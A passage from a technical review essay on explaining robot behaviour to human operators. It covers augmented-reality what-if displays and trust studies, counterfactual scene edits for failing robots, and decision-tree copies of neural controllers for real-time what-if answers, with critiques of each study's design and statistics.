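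Augmented reality would make some simulation errors easy to spot. If someone moved the bowl by 10 cm and the simulation still had it in the old place, the green box would appear beside the real bowl. But other errors would stay hidden. If the simulated rice pours smoothly but the real rice sticks together, the operator sees the green box in the right place, and the robot then makes a mess. A wrong indicator could therefore lead her to accept a pour she would otherwise have correctly rejected.

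This also affects the planned experiment, in which participants have to say whether a skill will succeed. In the fourth condition, the display includes an indicator that predicts this, so someone who copies the indicator will be right as often as the simulator is. To find out whether people can still judge for themselves, the experimenters would have to include some skills for which the indicator is wrong and count how often participants notice.

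### Higher trust without better judgement

The question about success has a right answer, so the accuracy of the answers could have been the main test. But Mueller and colleagues don't list accuracy among their metrics or mention it in their hypotheses. They also don't say how many of the skill models would be faulty.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring whether participants can tell sound robot skills from faulty ones. Suppose participants using one interface see five sound skills and five faulty ones, approve all ten, and report high trust. With another interface, participants approve the five sound skills and only one faulty one, and report moderate trust. The second interface is better at preventing accidents, but the first would score higher on trust. The research group later adopted a more suitable aim, as shown by the title of Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes's *Augmented Reality-Based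 Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*. Appropriate trust can mean less trust when a robot is unreliable.

An accuracy test would also need about 40 participants per condition, or 160 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 85%. This assumes that each participant judges one skill per task and that the answers are independent. Mueller and colleagues don't say how many participants they plan to recruit.

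Some of the comparisons would be hard to interpret whatever the measure. The plan does not specify whether baseline participants answer before or after the robot performs the skill. If they answer before, they have little to go on, and if they answer after, they have already seen whether it succeeded. If the third condition uses the new animations, it differs from the second in two ways, because participants would see several versions as well as the motion between waypoints. An improvement might then come from the animation alone. This is a real possibility, since a view of a single plan may already be useful. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot’s Eyes* describes a study in which people saw a robot's goal, planned route and safety zones through a smartphone, and suggests that this helps them predict what the robot will do. Adding a condition that animates one version at a time would separate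 the two effects.

### Feeling safe near a drone

An experiment from the same university shows that a good survey rating can reveal little. In *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality*, Chang, Luebbers and colleagues (2023) had 20 students collect toy blocks from bins in a room with a flying drone. Through a HoloLens 2 headset, the students saw a grid on the floor, coloured by a system called FENCES. Red squares belonged to the drone, blue squares to the student and yellow ones to nobody. The experimenters told the students to walk only on blue. Half of the students shared the floor with the drone, and the other half took turns with it.

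Partway through, the experimenters made the squares on the way back turn red for 60 seconds when a student reached a certain bin. Five of the 20 students walked back anyway, across red and yellow squares. Yet all 20 agreed that they had felt safe, with ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 and an average of 4.7. The ratings were distributed identically in the two groups, although students who shared the floor were closer to the drone on average.

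Chang and colleagues see this as potentially dangerous over-trust. But all the students saw the coloured floor, so there is no comparison group to show whether it made them feel safer than they should have. Chang and colleagues left out a condition without augmented reality partly because crossing the room would have been too dangerous. The sample was also small and included only science and engineering students. Five of the 20 would cross, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49% for that share.

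The students who crossed also disregarded the display. One assumed there was a glitch, and another said he could see that it was safe. Chang and colleagues conclude that these students trusted the drone to keep behaving as it had and distrusted the floor colours. Similarly, after several good runs, an operator might dismiss a red mark on a what-if display as a software error and approve the skill.

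The safety ratings are the more troubling result for the experiment Mueller and colleagues planned. Students who broke the safety rule gave ratings of 4 or 5, as everyone else did. If trust ratings for a robot arm also cluster near the top, researchers will not be able to use them to tell participants who noticed a faulty skill from those who approved it.

Students who thought the drone was more intelligent looked at it less often while they were on the grid. Chang and colleagues suggest that a robot that seems intelligent could reduce people's mental workload. But paying less attention may be harmful when an operator is supposed to catch faults. A smooth animation of a skill could have this effect if it makes the robot seem more capable than it is.

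Eleven of the students wanted to know more about the drone's intentions and priorities. Chang and colleagues think this information could help people decide what to do when something unexpected happens, but are unsure whether it would keep people on the blue squares or encourage them to choose their own route. They recommend telling people about a robot's limitations during training. For the skill with the 35 cm limit, the operator would need to know that only 1 sample in 740 met her request.

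## Finding the change of scene that makes a failing robot succeed

When a robot fails, the operator may be able to fix the problem by changing the scene instead of the skill. If an arm stopped short of its target or a vehicle turned back at a barrier, moving one object may be enough, provided the operator knows which one. As in the loan example, the model stays fixed while its input, here the scene, changes. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh published two systems in 2020 that use camera pictures to find such changes. A group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a third in 2023, which also uses the result to retrain the robot.

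### A network that redraws the scene

Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, trained a neural network called cGen to redraw a camera picture so that the robot's controller would give a different result. Once trained, cGen turns any picture into a counterfactual one in a single pass, whereas Wachter and colleagues' method runs a new search for every input.

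The version for robots combines three networks:

- The generator takes a picture and returns an altered one. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from the code.
- The predictor estimates from a picture what the robot will achieve. Its weights stay fixed throughout.
- The classifier tells real camera pictures from altered ones.

The generator and the classifier train in turn. The generator adjusts its weights to lower its loss, then the classifier learns to recognise the latest altered pictures, and so on. The generator's loss is

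0.8 × L_g + 0.1 × L_c + 0.1 × L_p

L_g measures how far the altered picture is from the original, and L_p measures how far the predicted result is from the desired one. They correspond to the two terms in the standard formula. L_c is high when the classifier classifies the picture as altered, so it penalises implausible scenes. Smith and Ramamoorthy chose the three weights after a short search.

This loss will tend to make the generator add a cube rather than move one, although on a real table moving a cube is usually easier than finding another. Suppose L_g and L_p are mean squared errors, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the predictor predicts that the gripper will stop 0.3 units short of its target. Leaving L_c aside, an unaltered picture has a loss of 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. If the generator adds a cube that covers 1% of the picture and differs from the background by 0.5, and the predictor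 now predicts that the gripper will reach its target, the loss falls to 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.002. Moving an existing cube by more than its own width changes the pixels in two places, so the loss is 0.004.

Smith and Ramamoorthy first tried a simpler version, without a predictor, on ordinary image classification. It turned handwritten zeros into eights that kept the shape of the zero, and it added smiles to photographs of celebrities by making small changes around the lips. It did worse with sunglasses. Most of the altered faces had only noise where the glasses should be, and one had two black circles over the eyes and more noise across the face. A generator can evidently change the right part of a picture without drawing anything that a person could put there.

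### A green cube on a real table

The main robot test used a PR2, a research robot with two arms. Its left gripper had to reach a red object by moving from one object on the table to the next. If the next object was beyond a set distance, the gripper stayed where it was and the task failed.

Smith and Ramamoorthy wrote this controller by hand, using standard image processing such as edge detection. cGen can't train against such a controller, because training requires calculating how the result would change if each pixel changed slightly. So they trained a neural network on pairs of pictures and controller results, and used this surrogate model as the predictor. Its output is zero if the gripper reaches the target, and otherwise the distance from the gripper's last position to the next object.

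In one failed run, the gripper stopped at a blue cube because the red one was too far away. cGen produced a picture with a green cube in the gap between them. Smith and Ramamoorthy put a green cube on the table and ran the original controller, and the gripper reached the red cube. In another scene, cGen added two objects to close the gap. Smith and Ramamoorthy report that the controller also succeeded with these other counterfactuals, but give no success rate.

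The real run matters because cGen had trained only against the surrogate, and a picture could have worked on the surrogate but still left the original controller stuck. The test was easy, though, because anyone who knows the distance rule can see that a cube in the gap will help. The PR2 also had not learned its skill from anyone. The result shows that the image generator can find a change that works in the real world, but it is only weak evidence that the method would work for a skill with no simple rule.

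The picture a person sees also differs slightly from the one cGen optimised. To remove noise, Smith and Ramamoorthy passed the generator's output through another autoencoder trained on real pictures. This makes the new cube easier to recognise, but the prediction is for the noisy picture. Only running the predictor again on the clean picture would show whether it still holds.

### Obstacles on a simulated oil platform

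Smith and Ramamoorthy's second robot experiment did use a learned model. An operator drove a Husky, a wheeled robot, around the four corners of a simulated oil platform. A neural network learned to predict the robot's position at each of the next five seconds from pictures taken above it. The robot can follow these predictions to drive itself.

This experiment used a variational autoencoder, which organises its codes so that similar codes produce similar pictures. The system searched through the codes for each new picture and each new goal. This keeps the altered scenes closer to the training pictures, but the system can no longer produce a counterfactual in one pass.

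Smith and Ramamoorthy gave the system goal paths that differed from the predicted ones. In one scene, a green barrier crossed the hallway, and the system replaced it with two barriers that had a gap between them. The new predicted path came closer to the goal path but did not match it. They explain that no demonstration included a barrier on the right side only, so the classifier rejected a scene that would have suited the goal better.

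An operator could have produced that scene by dragging the barrier aside, but the system would not suggest it because it judged plausibility by similarity to the demonstrations. In other scenes, it added and removed obstacles or rotated the whole scene, although an oil platform cannot be rotated. All of these results are predicted paths, which the researchers did not test by driving the robot through the altered scenes.

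The researchers also compared three learned controllers by the size of the change each needed. The first had trained with cones and barriers, the second with cones only and the third without obstacles. All three were about equally sensitive to random noise added to the pictures, but cGen revealed differences between them. Over ten scenes, the first controller needed the smallest changes and came close to its goals. The second came about as close but needed larger changes, and it did worse in both scenes with a barrier. The third needed the largest changes and ended farthest from its goals, and it did about as well as the others only in a scene without obstacles.

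An operator would learn from this that the second controller has a problem with barriers, which she could not learn from the noise test. But she has to interpret a small change carefully. Smith and Ramamoorthy treat it as a sign of robustness, because someone can restore a working scene with little effort. In a search for the nearest failure, a small change means that the robot is easily made to fail. They describe that search as one of their aims, but in all their robot experiments they search for a way to reach a goal.

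### Editing the picture by hand

In their other paper of the same year, *Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis*, Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020) have the operator make the change herself. They used the same kind of robot on the simulated platform. Their system infers from a demonstration which areas the operator visited and in what order, and writes this as a short program. It then trains one neural network for each leg of the route. Five demonstrations supplied about 11,000 training examples.

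Each network takes the robot's speed and a picture of 100 by 100 pixels centred on the robot, and predicts the robot's next positions. The robot drives towards a predicted position, then the network predicts again. The operator therefore sees where the robot will aim, as predicted by the controller itself rather than by a surrogate.

For the what-if test, the researchers added demonstrations in which obstacles blocked the way. The operator made a U-turn whenever she met a certain arrangement with a green barrier, and the network learned to predict the U-turn. An operator then erased the barrier from the picture, and the predicted path continued along the hallway. Other edits put different obstacles in front of the robot, and the network predicted a path for each. Smith and Ramamoorthy conclude that the operator can infer that the barrier caused the U-turn and can find an arrangement that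 lets the robot continue, without moving a real barrier.

The system can also help her decide what to edit. It slides a black patch the size of the robot across the picture and records how far each position shifts the predicted path. It then highlights the objects that, when covered, cause a large shift. The patch is not a realistic obstacle, but it can narrow the search to two or three objects.

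The researchers demonstrated the software but did not test whether it helped operators understand the robot better, or run the robot in the edited scenes. They warn that a controller's behaviour is undefined in conditions it was not trained on, and an edit can easily create such conditions. For instance, if the operator paints over the barrier in a slightly wrong shade, the network may respond to the patch of paint. They suggest using more advanced tools to remove objects where the background is not uniform.

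In *Self-Explainable Robots in Remote Environments*, Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues (2021) combined the two Edinburgh systems in a demonstration. The operator can use counterfactual analysis to find out what would have to change for the robot to follow a given path. The interface also describes what the robot is doing, in messages such as "Turning left to avoid a barrel". The researchers left the evaluation of these messages for later.

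### Who should ask the question?

An operator who edits the scene herself can test for failure as easily as for success. She can put a barrel in an awkward place and see whether the path goes around it. She also knows which objects she can move and which arrangements are likely to occur. cGen's output reflects this knowledge only if someone builds it into the loss or the training images.

She can miss the cause because she tests only what she suspects. Suppose the robot turns back because of a shadow beside the barrier. She erases the barrier, then the cones, and the predicted path still makes a U-turn. After ten such edits she still doesn't know the cause, and she may conclude that the robot is simply unreliable. Worse, if she accidentally erased the shadow along with the barrier, the predicted path would continue down the hallway and she would wrongly blame the barrier.

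A search doesn't depend on her suspicions, and finding nothing is also informative if the search covers every allowed change. But someone has to specify the result to aim for, the changes allowed and how to measure their size. In the PR2 test, cGen searched only for a way to make the robot succeed, so it could not have revealed a nearby failure. To judge whether a skill is valid, she would want to ask her own questions about the scenes she expects and also search for failures she hasn't thought of.

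### Asking the person what should matter

Knowing which change would have led to success isn't enough to decide how to fix the failure. Suppose a robot can pick up a ceramic mug but crashes when the mug is glass. People don't want to replace their glass mugs with ceramic ones, so the robot should learn to handle both, unless the person regards the glass one as a cup and wants the robot to leave it alone.

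Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, built a system around this choice. After a failure, the person demonstrates the desired behaviour once in the same scene. The system then edits features of the objects, such as colour and shape, and runs the policy in each edited scene. It looks for the smallest number of changes that makes the policy act as the person did. In symbols, it minimises the number of changed features subject to

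|a_t(edited scene) − a_t(person)| < ε at every step t

where a_t is the action at step t and ε is a small tolerance. The person's demonstration takes the place of a target value that someone would otherwise have to choose. Because the search treats the policy as a black box, it doesn't need a surrogate.

The system shows the person the failed run, the successful run in the edited scene and the feature that differs. It asks whether that feature should affect the task. If she says no, the system makes many copies of her demonstration, keeping the actions the same but giving the feature a different value in each, and trains the policy further on them. The cycle repeats until she no longer reports a failure.

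In VIMA, the most complex of the study's three simulated settings, an object can have any of 81 colours. If colour is irrelevant to the task, one demonstration can be copied to supply an example for every colour, which reduces the number of demonstrations needed. *A faster way to teach a robot* (Zewe, 2023) quotes Andi Peng, the lead researcher, as wanting to demonstrate "with just one mug" instead of 30,000. The copies are useful only if the changed feature is in fact irrelevant. A glass mug that is heavier or more slippery than a ceramic one may need a different grip, and replaying the old actions would then teach the robot to drop it.

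The search grows quickly with the number of features changed. Each VIMA object has one of 29 shapes and one of 81 colours, so with two objects there are 216 ways to change one feature but 16,144 ways to change two. Peng and colleagues used exhaustive search with privileged information about the order of the objects, and checked whether an object's presence affected the policy before trying changes to its features. They acknowledge that this may not be practical elsewhere. The method also relies on designers to list the features in advance and on an editor that can change each one. It treats a feature as irrelevant either for one specific value or for all values, so a user can't specify that blue and green are fine but red is not.

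### Can people identify the cause of a failure?

Peng and colleagues first ran a pilot in which five people had to pick out the task-relevant features in VIMA without seeing any counterfactuals. None did better than chance. Two included too many features because they didn't know what would affect the robot, and the other three included too few. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, these three chose the goal's colour but overlooked its shape, because they assumed the goal would always be a pan.

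The main study had 20 participants, of whom 10% had worked with machine learning. It used three simulated settings:

| Setting | Task | Features that can change |
|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation | Move to a goal object | 4 colours |
| Minigrid | Fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | 4 colours |
| VIMA | Use a robot arm to put one object on another | 29 shapes and 81 colours |

In each task, a policy failed because an object had changed, a distracting object had appeared, or something outside the list of features was different, such as the goal's position. Participants saw the failure and said which feature, if any, had caused it and whether that feature should matter for the task. They then saw a counterfactual run and answered again. Each person completed 12 tasks, and there were 240 responses in all.

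Participants were significantly more accurate with counterfactuals in all three settings (p < .001), and the improvement was greatest in VIMA. This is some of the earliest direct evidence that a change of scene found by a system helps people understand a robot's failure. The evidence is weaker than one might infer from the p-value, for two reasons.

Peng and colleagues describe their study as between-subject, which normally means that different people see different conditions. But in their procedure, the counterfactual comes after an answer based on the failure alone. If the same people gave both answers, some of the improvement could come from having a second look. Their significance test also treats responses as independent, although each person gave twelve.

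Second, the display almost contains the answer. If the robot fails with a blue goal and succeeds with a red one, a participant only has to notice the difference to name colour as the cause. Having the system make the diagnosis may be exactly what a user needs, but a correct answer doesn't show that she could diagnose the next failure on her own. In the study, the system could also rely on an ideal demonstrator, whereas a real user would have to give her own demonstration.

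It is harder for the system to decide on its own whether a feature should matter. When the task specified the feature, as in "go to the blue object", participants correctly rejected a counterfactual with another colour 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly from those for matching tasks where the feature was irrelevant. In the other 21% of cases, participants treated the specified feature as irrelevant. If the system acted on that answer, it would train the robot to ignore something the user had asked for. These participants were told the goal, whereas a user at home has to work out what she wants.

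Peng and colleagues measured the gain in training by comparing four ways of choosing which feature to vary: at random, from answers given without counterfactuals, from answers given with them, and from perfect feedback. They tested each retrained policy on ten tasks. The policy improved more efficiently when the feedback was more accurate.

This result follows largely from the design of the comparison. For each group of participants, the system varied the correct feature as often as that group had identified it, and a random feature the rest of the time. Suppose retraining succeeds 90% of the time with the correct feature and 50% with a random one. A group that is right 40% of the time would then get 66% success, and a group that is right 80% of the time would get 82%. The experiment confirms that varying the right feature helps, but the evidence on whether people can identify that feature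 still comes from the accuracy test.

Participants saw only policies that had failed, so they never had to decide whether to approve one. A counterfactual of this kind could still help with that decision. If an operator learns that the robot succeeds with red objects and fails with blue ones, she knows that the skill depends on colour. She then has a reason to reject it for a kitchen with mugs of different colours, even if every run so far has used a red one.

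### When the altered scene misleads

All three systems can propose a scene that wouldn't help. The scene may be impossible, such as one with a half-drawn cube or a rotated platform. An operator will often notice this, so an impossible scene mostly wastes her time. A wrong prediction about a realistic scene is more serious because, like a wrong success mark in the headset, it could lead her to let the robot run.

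Searching makes such errors more likely to reach her. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible changes would fix the failure, and a predictor correctly labels all 10 as fixes but also mislabels 5% of the others as fixes. It would then label about 60 changes as fixes, and only one in six would work. So an error rate that seems low on ordinary pictures can leave most of the suggested fixes wrong. cGen's classifier is meant to exclude unrealistic pictures, but it can't detect the predictor's errors on realistic ones.

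The reliable check is to build the altered scene and run the robot in it. Only the PR2 test did this on a physical robot:

| Test | Who chose the change | How the result was predicted | Did the robot run in the altered scene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cGen with the PR2 | The system | A neural copy of a hand-written controller | Yes, on a real table |
| cGen with the Husky | The system | A learned model of the robot's path | No |
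| Picture editing with the Husky | The operator | The networks that steer the robot | No |
| Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation | The system, with a person's confirmation | The policy itself, run in the edited scene | Only in simulation |

In Peng and colleagues' study, the predicted run is the policy's own behaviour, so it can't misrepresent the policy, but it could differ from what would happen in the real world if the simulator draws glass badly or gives it the wrong weight. According to Zewe, the researchers hoped to test the method on real robots next.

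### What has followed

These early results, from 2020 and 2023, came from small networks and tidy scenes. The largest images in Peng and colleagues' study were 80 by 80 pixels. Later researchers have also generated counterfactuals, but mostly to train robots and less often to inform the people who supervise them.

*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts from successful runs on real robots and uses a generative model to make realistic videos of how they could have gone wrong. The videos change the robot's actions but keep the task the same. To address the problem of impossible scenes, a filter discards videos in which the task makes no sense, the picture is incoherent or the motion is unsafe. A second model learns from the remaining videos to recognise a failure and propose a corrective movement. It reached a correction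 accuracy of 81.3%, compared with 19.7% for earlier methods, and enabled physical robots to recover from failures.

Robots can also adapt without asking anyone. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), the robot compares the results of its actions with its predictions and updates an internal estimate of the physical conditions, without changing its network weights. This could help with a mug that is unexpectedly heavy, but it can't reveal whether the user wants that mug, which is what Peng and colleagues ask the user.

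*WhatIf* (2026) addresses whether the robot could have succeeded in the original scene, a question that should come before any search for a new one. The method infers conditions such as mass and friction from the failed attempt, then predicts how other actions would have turned out under the same conditions, which is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. If the best alternative would have done better, the choice of action was at fault. Otherwise, the failure was unavoidable in that situation, and the operator would have to change the scene or the task.

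Predictors have become far more capable since 2020, but they are still most likely to go wrong when the scene changes. *GreenWAM* (2026) presents a model that generates video of the predicted outcome as it controls the robot, and reviews 20 of its failures in familiar scenes and 20 in randomised ones. In 19 of the familiar-scene cases, the video correctly predicted what would happen, including the failure. In the randomised scenes, 13 of the 20 failures occurred because the model misinterpreted the changed scene. Either the video differed from the real outcome, or the robot grasped the wrong object and the video had shown it doing so.

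Some predictors also have trouble telling failure from success. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) compares two sets of training examples for such a model, each with 140 failures. One set contained ordinary failures by a policy. The other contained counterfactual failures, made by replaying a successful run up to a certain point and then altering it. The model was tested on 484 new failures and their successful counterparts. After training on ordinary failures, it scored the successes only 0.014 higher on average, so an operator relying on it would have had almost no warning that a proposed change of scene was going to fail. After training on counterfactual failures, the difference was 0.124. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the beginnings shared with successful runs may not fully explain the improvement.

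## Answering what-if questions with a decision tree that copies the controller

Smith and Ramamoorthy copied a hand-written controller into a neural network because their search needed a neural network. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) instead copied neural controllers into decision trees. A computer can search these trees in a fraction of a second, so an operator could ask what-if questions while the robot is moving. For example, she might ask why a docking vessel is pushing forward instead of braking, and the answer would be a similar state in which the controller would have braked.

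### A linear formula in each leaf

A decision tree sorts inputs using a series of yes-or-no tests. In a linear model tree, each test compares one input variable with a threshold, for example by checking whether the vessel is within 20 m of the quay. Each leaf, where the tests end, holds one linear formula for each of the robot's outputs. The tree divides all possible states into boxes and approximates the controller with linear formulas inside each box.

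The more complex of the two test cases is a vessel that docks in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. Its controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. The tree uses eight of the controller's inputs: the vessel's position relative to the berth (two numbers), its heading error, three velocities, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The controller's five outputs are the force and angle of each of the two rear thrusters and the force of the front one.

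In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) collected data for the tree by letting the controller steer from 800 starting points and recording each state with the controller's response. The tree begins as a single leaf. The algorithm tries thresholds across the range of an input, fits formulas to the data on either side, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest squared error between the formulas and the controller's outputs. It then splits the new leaves the same way until the tree reaches a set size or no acceptable split remains. The algorithm doesn't use the reward, because the tree only has to copy the controller, including its mistakes.

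This procedure can miss a good split that becomes available only after a poor one. The researchers got better results by making the algorithm consider position and heading first, then obstacles, then velocities. The tree they used for counterfactuals has 312 leaves, and a state reaches a leaf after 3 to 12 tests.

A tree with 312 leaves is too large to take in at a glance. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a surrogate can be simpler for the same accuracy if it copies the model only in a small region. But a small tree built around the current state would have to be rebuilt for each question, which is often too slow for a moving robot.

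### Searching the leaves

The most thorough way to find a counterfactual in such a tree is to check every leaf. The operator first states a range of acceptable outputs. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) recommends a range because a tree may not be able to produce the exact value requested. For each leaf, the computer checks whether any point in the leaf's box gives an output in that range and, if so, finds the one closest to the current state. It then returns the closest point across all leaves.

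*Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) uses this approach for trees that sort inputs into classes. It finds the nearest counterfactual because every state belongs to exactly one leaf, so the nearest counterfactual overall must also be the nearest one in its leaf. The same reasoning applies when the leaves hold formulas instead of classes.

Take an invented tree with two leaves. Its only input is the distance to the quay, from 0 to 100 m, and its only output is the forward thrust in kilonewtons (kN):

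- At 20 m or less, thrust = 2 × distance − 30.
- Beyond 20 m, thrust = 0.5 × distance + 5.

The vessel is 40 m away, so the tree predicts a thrust of 25 kN. The operator asks when the thrust would have been between 5 and 18 kN. In the outer leaf, the thrust falls to 18 kN at 26 m. In the inner leaf, it is between 5 and 10 kN from 17.5 to 20 m, so the suitable distance nearest to the current one is 20 m. The search returns 26 m because it is closer to 40 m, and the explanation is that the thrust would have been 18 kN if the vessel had been 14 m closer.

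If she asks when the vessel would have reversed with at least 10 kN of thrust, the search can skip the outer leaf, where the thrust is always above 15 kN. The inner formula gives −10 kN at 10 m, so the vessel would have had to be 30 m closer. The steps are the same with eight inputs and five outputs, but all five formulas have to give acceptable values at the same point.

As a shortcut, Gjærum and colleagues rank the leaves by how many branches separate them from the current state's leaf, and search only as many leaves as they want explanations. This assumes that the tree places similar regions close together, which can fail badly at the first split. If a larger tree also began by splitting at 20 m, a vessel at 21 m would be only a metre from states whose leaves come last in the ranking. As printed, the ranking procedure stops before it reaches the top of the tree, so it would leave those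 leaves out.

Within each leaf, the search should find a small change to the state that alters few inputs but changes the output as much as possible. If the operator names an output she expected, the search should instead get as close to that output as possible. Some signs in the printed formulas are wrong, so minimising them would favour changing more inputs and push the output away from the one she named. The text makes the intention clear, so this may only be a misprint, but anyone reusing the method would have to correct it.

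The search is fast because the researchers build the tree once, in advance, and each question then involves only linear formulas and the limits of a few boxes. Across 250 states on a laptop processor, a counterfactual took an average of 0.036 seconds for the docking vessel and 0.21 seconds for the other test case, a pendulum. Gjærum and colleagues report that ranking the leaves takes the most time, so it is odd that the pendulum was nearly six times slower when its tree has only 220 leaves. They do not explain the difference. Both times are shorter than a person needs to read the answer, but the pendulum will have moved by the time they finish reading.

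### How closely the trees match the controller

The tree's formulas predict what the tree would do, but the neural network steers the vessel. Gjærum and colleagues measured the difference between the two for several docking trees. The largest comes from an earlier paper, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*. The errors are percentages of each output's full range, and the table gives the lowest and highest figure among the five outputs:

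| Leaves | Order in which the algorithm considered inputs | Mean error | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 681 | Any | 7.6–9.3% | 11.5–15.9% |
| 467 | Any | 3.8–7.8% | 6.8–11.2% |
| 100 | Position and heading, obstacles, velocities | 1.8–2.7% | 4.1–5.5% |
| 312 | Position and heading, obstacles, velocities | 1.3–2.2% | 3.5–4.6% |

The researchers tested the 681-leaf tree on different runs, so its figures are only roughly comparable with the others. They give no such figures for the pendulum tree.

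An operator can't tell from a mean error of about 2% how often the tree is badly wrong. For one rear thruster, the 312-leaf tree had a mean error of 3.55 kN and a standard deviation of 7.78 kN. The standard deviation is more than twice the mean error, but it would be only about 1.25 times the mean error if the errors followed a bell curve around zero. The tree must therefore make some large errors among many small ones. For example, the two figures would roughly fit a tree that is exactly right in four states out of five and wrong by 17 kN, a tenth of the thruster's range, in the fifth. They would also fit other patterns, including rarer but larger errors.

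Small errors can add up when the tree steers the vessel itself. Gjærum and colleagues show a run along a tight path near the harbour's edge where the neural network docked but the 312-leaf tree, starting from the same point, failed. The 681-leaf tree crashed about 3% more often than the network. When only the tree crashed, the two usually behaved similarly until the end. They differed most in runs where the network crashed, which are the runs an operator most needs to understand. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large disagreement between tree and network could trigger an alarm for a supervisor.

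These errors may also be larger for counterfactual states, because the researchers measured them on states that occurred during runs, and a counterfactual state may never have occurred. For example, the vessel might be in its usual place but drifting sideways at twice its usual speed, and the tree may have had no data for that state. The tree's output also jumps when a state crosses from one leaf to another, as when the thrust rises from 10 to 15 kN at 20 m in the invented example. The real network has no such jumps, so a sudden change in output across a boundary may come entirely from the tree.

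### Checking the answer with the controller

Gjærum and colleagues use the tree only to find the counterfactual state. They then feed that state into the neural network and report the action it outputs. *LIMEtree* (2020), which presents a method for explaining classifiers, also recommends answering what-if questions by running the original model directly when this is fast enough. An operator who gets such an answer can be sure that the network would have taken the reported action in that state.

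This check takes little computation and is worth doing, but the answer may still not be the one she needs. Suppose she asked for a thrust of 18 kN or less, and the tree suggests 26 m. The network would in fact have produced 22 kN there, so a statement to that effect is true but doesn't meet her request. The computer can detect this and continue searching.

The check can expose a false alarm, but it can't detect a closer counterfactual that the tree missed. Suppose the network's thrust has already fallen to 18 kN at 32 m and is 16 kN at 26 m. The answer "14 m closer" passes the check, although 8 m would have been enough. This is most serious when she wants to know how near the vessel is to doing something dangerous. She would think the margin was 14 m and might approve a controller that she would have rejected if she had known it was 8 m.

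*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) makes the general point that an explanation can agree fully with a model's output without faithfully describing the model's behaviour. Gjærum (2023) likewise writes in a doctoral thesis that the validity of these explanations depends on how similar the tree is to the original model. The check reduces that dependence, but the tree still determines which states the network evaluates.

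The operator also can't tell from a correct answer about one thruster setting whether the vessel will dock safely. Marfil and colleagues place the method on the top level of Pearl's ladder of causation, but the tree doesn't model how the vessel moves, so it can't show how the whole docking would have gone.

### States that cannot exist

A neural network returns an action for any input, even one that is physically impossible. The pendulum's controller receives the horizontal and vertical position of the free end and the speed of rotation. The free end has to stay on a circle, so it can't move sideways without also moving up or down, except to the mirror-image position. A search that prefers to change only one input will therefore tend to choose a position that would require a pendulum of a different length.

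Gjærum and colleagues solved this by building another tree that uses the pendulum's angle instead of the two positions. They report that its counterfactuals were always possible. Another option is to constrain the search to the circle, though this can make the calculation harder.

They expect the docking vessel to be much more difficult because some of its inputs depend on others. In a fixed harbour, the vessel's position and heading determine the distance to the nearest obstacle. A counterfactual that changes this distance without moving the vessel therefore describes a different harbour. That could be useful if the operator wants to know what would happen if another boat were moored there. But if she takes it as a statement about the present harbour, it will mislead her, and she won't be able to tell from the network's response.

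Gjærum and colleagues illustrate their counterfactuals with three pictures of the pendulum, one of them impossible, and a single docking state. They do not measure how often the search reaches a requested output, how close its answers are to the nearest possible ones, or how many docking answers are physically possible. They acknowledge that a different objective might have produced better counterfactuals. The results show that the method is fast but give little evidence of how good its answers usually are.

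*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) avoids the surrogate by changing the actions instead of the state. The method looks for a small change to the actions in a recorded run that would have earned a higher total reward. In a simulated diabetes treatment, for example, a slightly different series of insulin doses raises the reward over one hour from 12.8 to 13.7. To find such alternatives, the method trains a new policy in the simulator and penalises it for departing from the recorded actions.

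Because the run starts from a real state and follows the simulator, it can't contain a pendulum of the wrong length. But it shows what a better controller could have done, not what this controller would do in a different state. An operator could still use such runs to spot a weak controller, if small changes to the controller's actions often lead to much better results and the reward reflects what she cares about.

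### No test with operators

Gjærum and colleagues did not test whether their counterfactuals help anyone understand or judge a controller, and left this for future work. In the docking example, they present the counterfactual as a table because it has too many changes to fit in a sentence.

Earlier work on displays by Gjærum and colleagues suggests that a counterfactual like this would be hard to use on board. They designed one display for developers, who can study a recorded run at leisure, and another for seafarers, who may have to intervene quickly. The seafarers' display draws the thrust on a picture of the vessel and shows which of four groups of inputs (distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading) most influenced the current action. It does not show a counterfactual. The researchers simplified the display because they thought a seafarer under time pressure could not take in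 every input separately, but they had not yet tested it with users. A counterfactual for the same vessel can list changes to eight inputs and five outputs.

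## Tests of whether people can find a flawed agent from counterfactuals

The experiments that come closest to testing how well operators judge a learned policy used agents that play simple games or drive a simulated car. The researchers knew which agent was flawed, or which action could have prevented a crash, so they could score people's answers as right or wrong.

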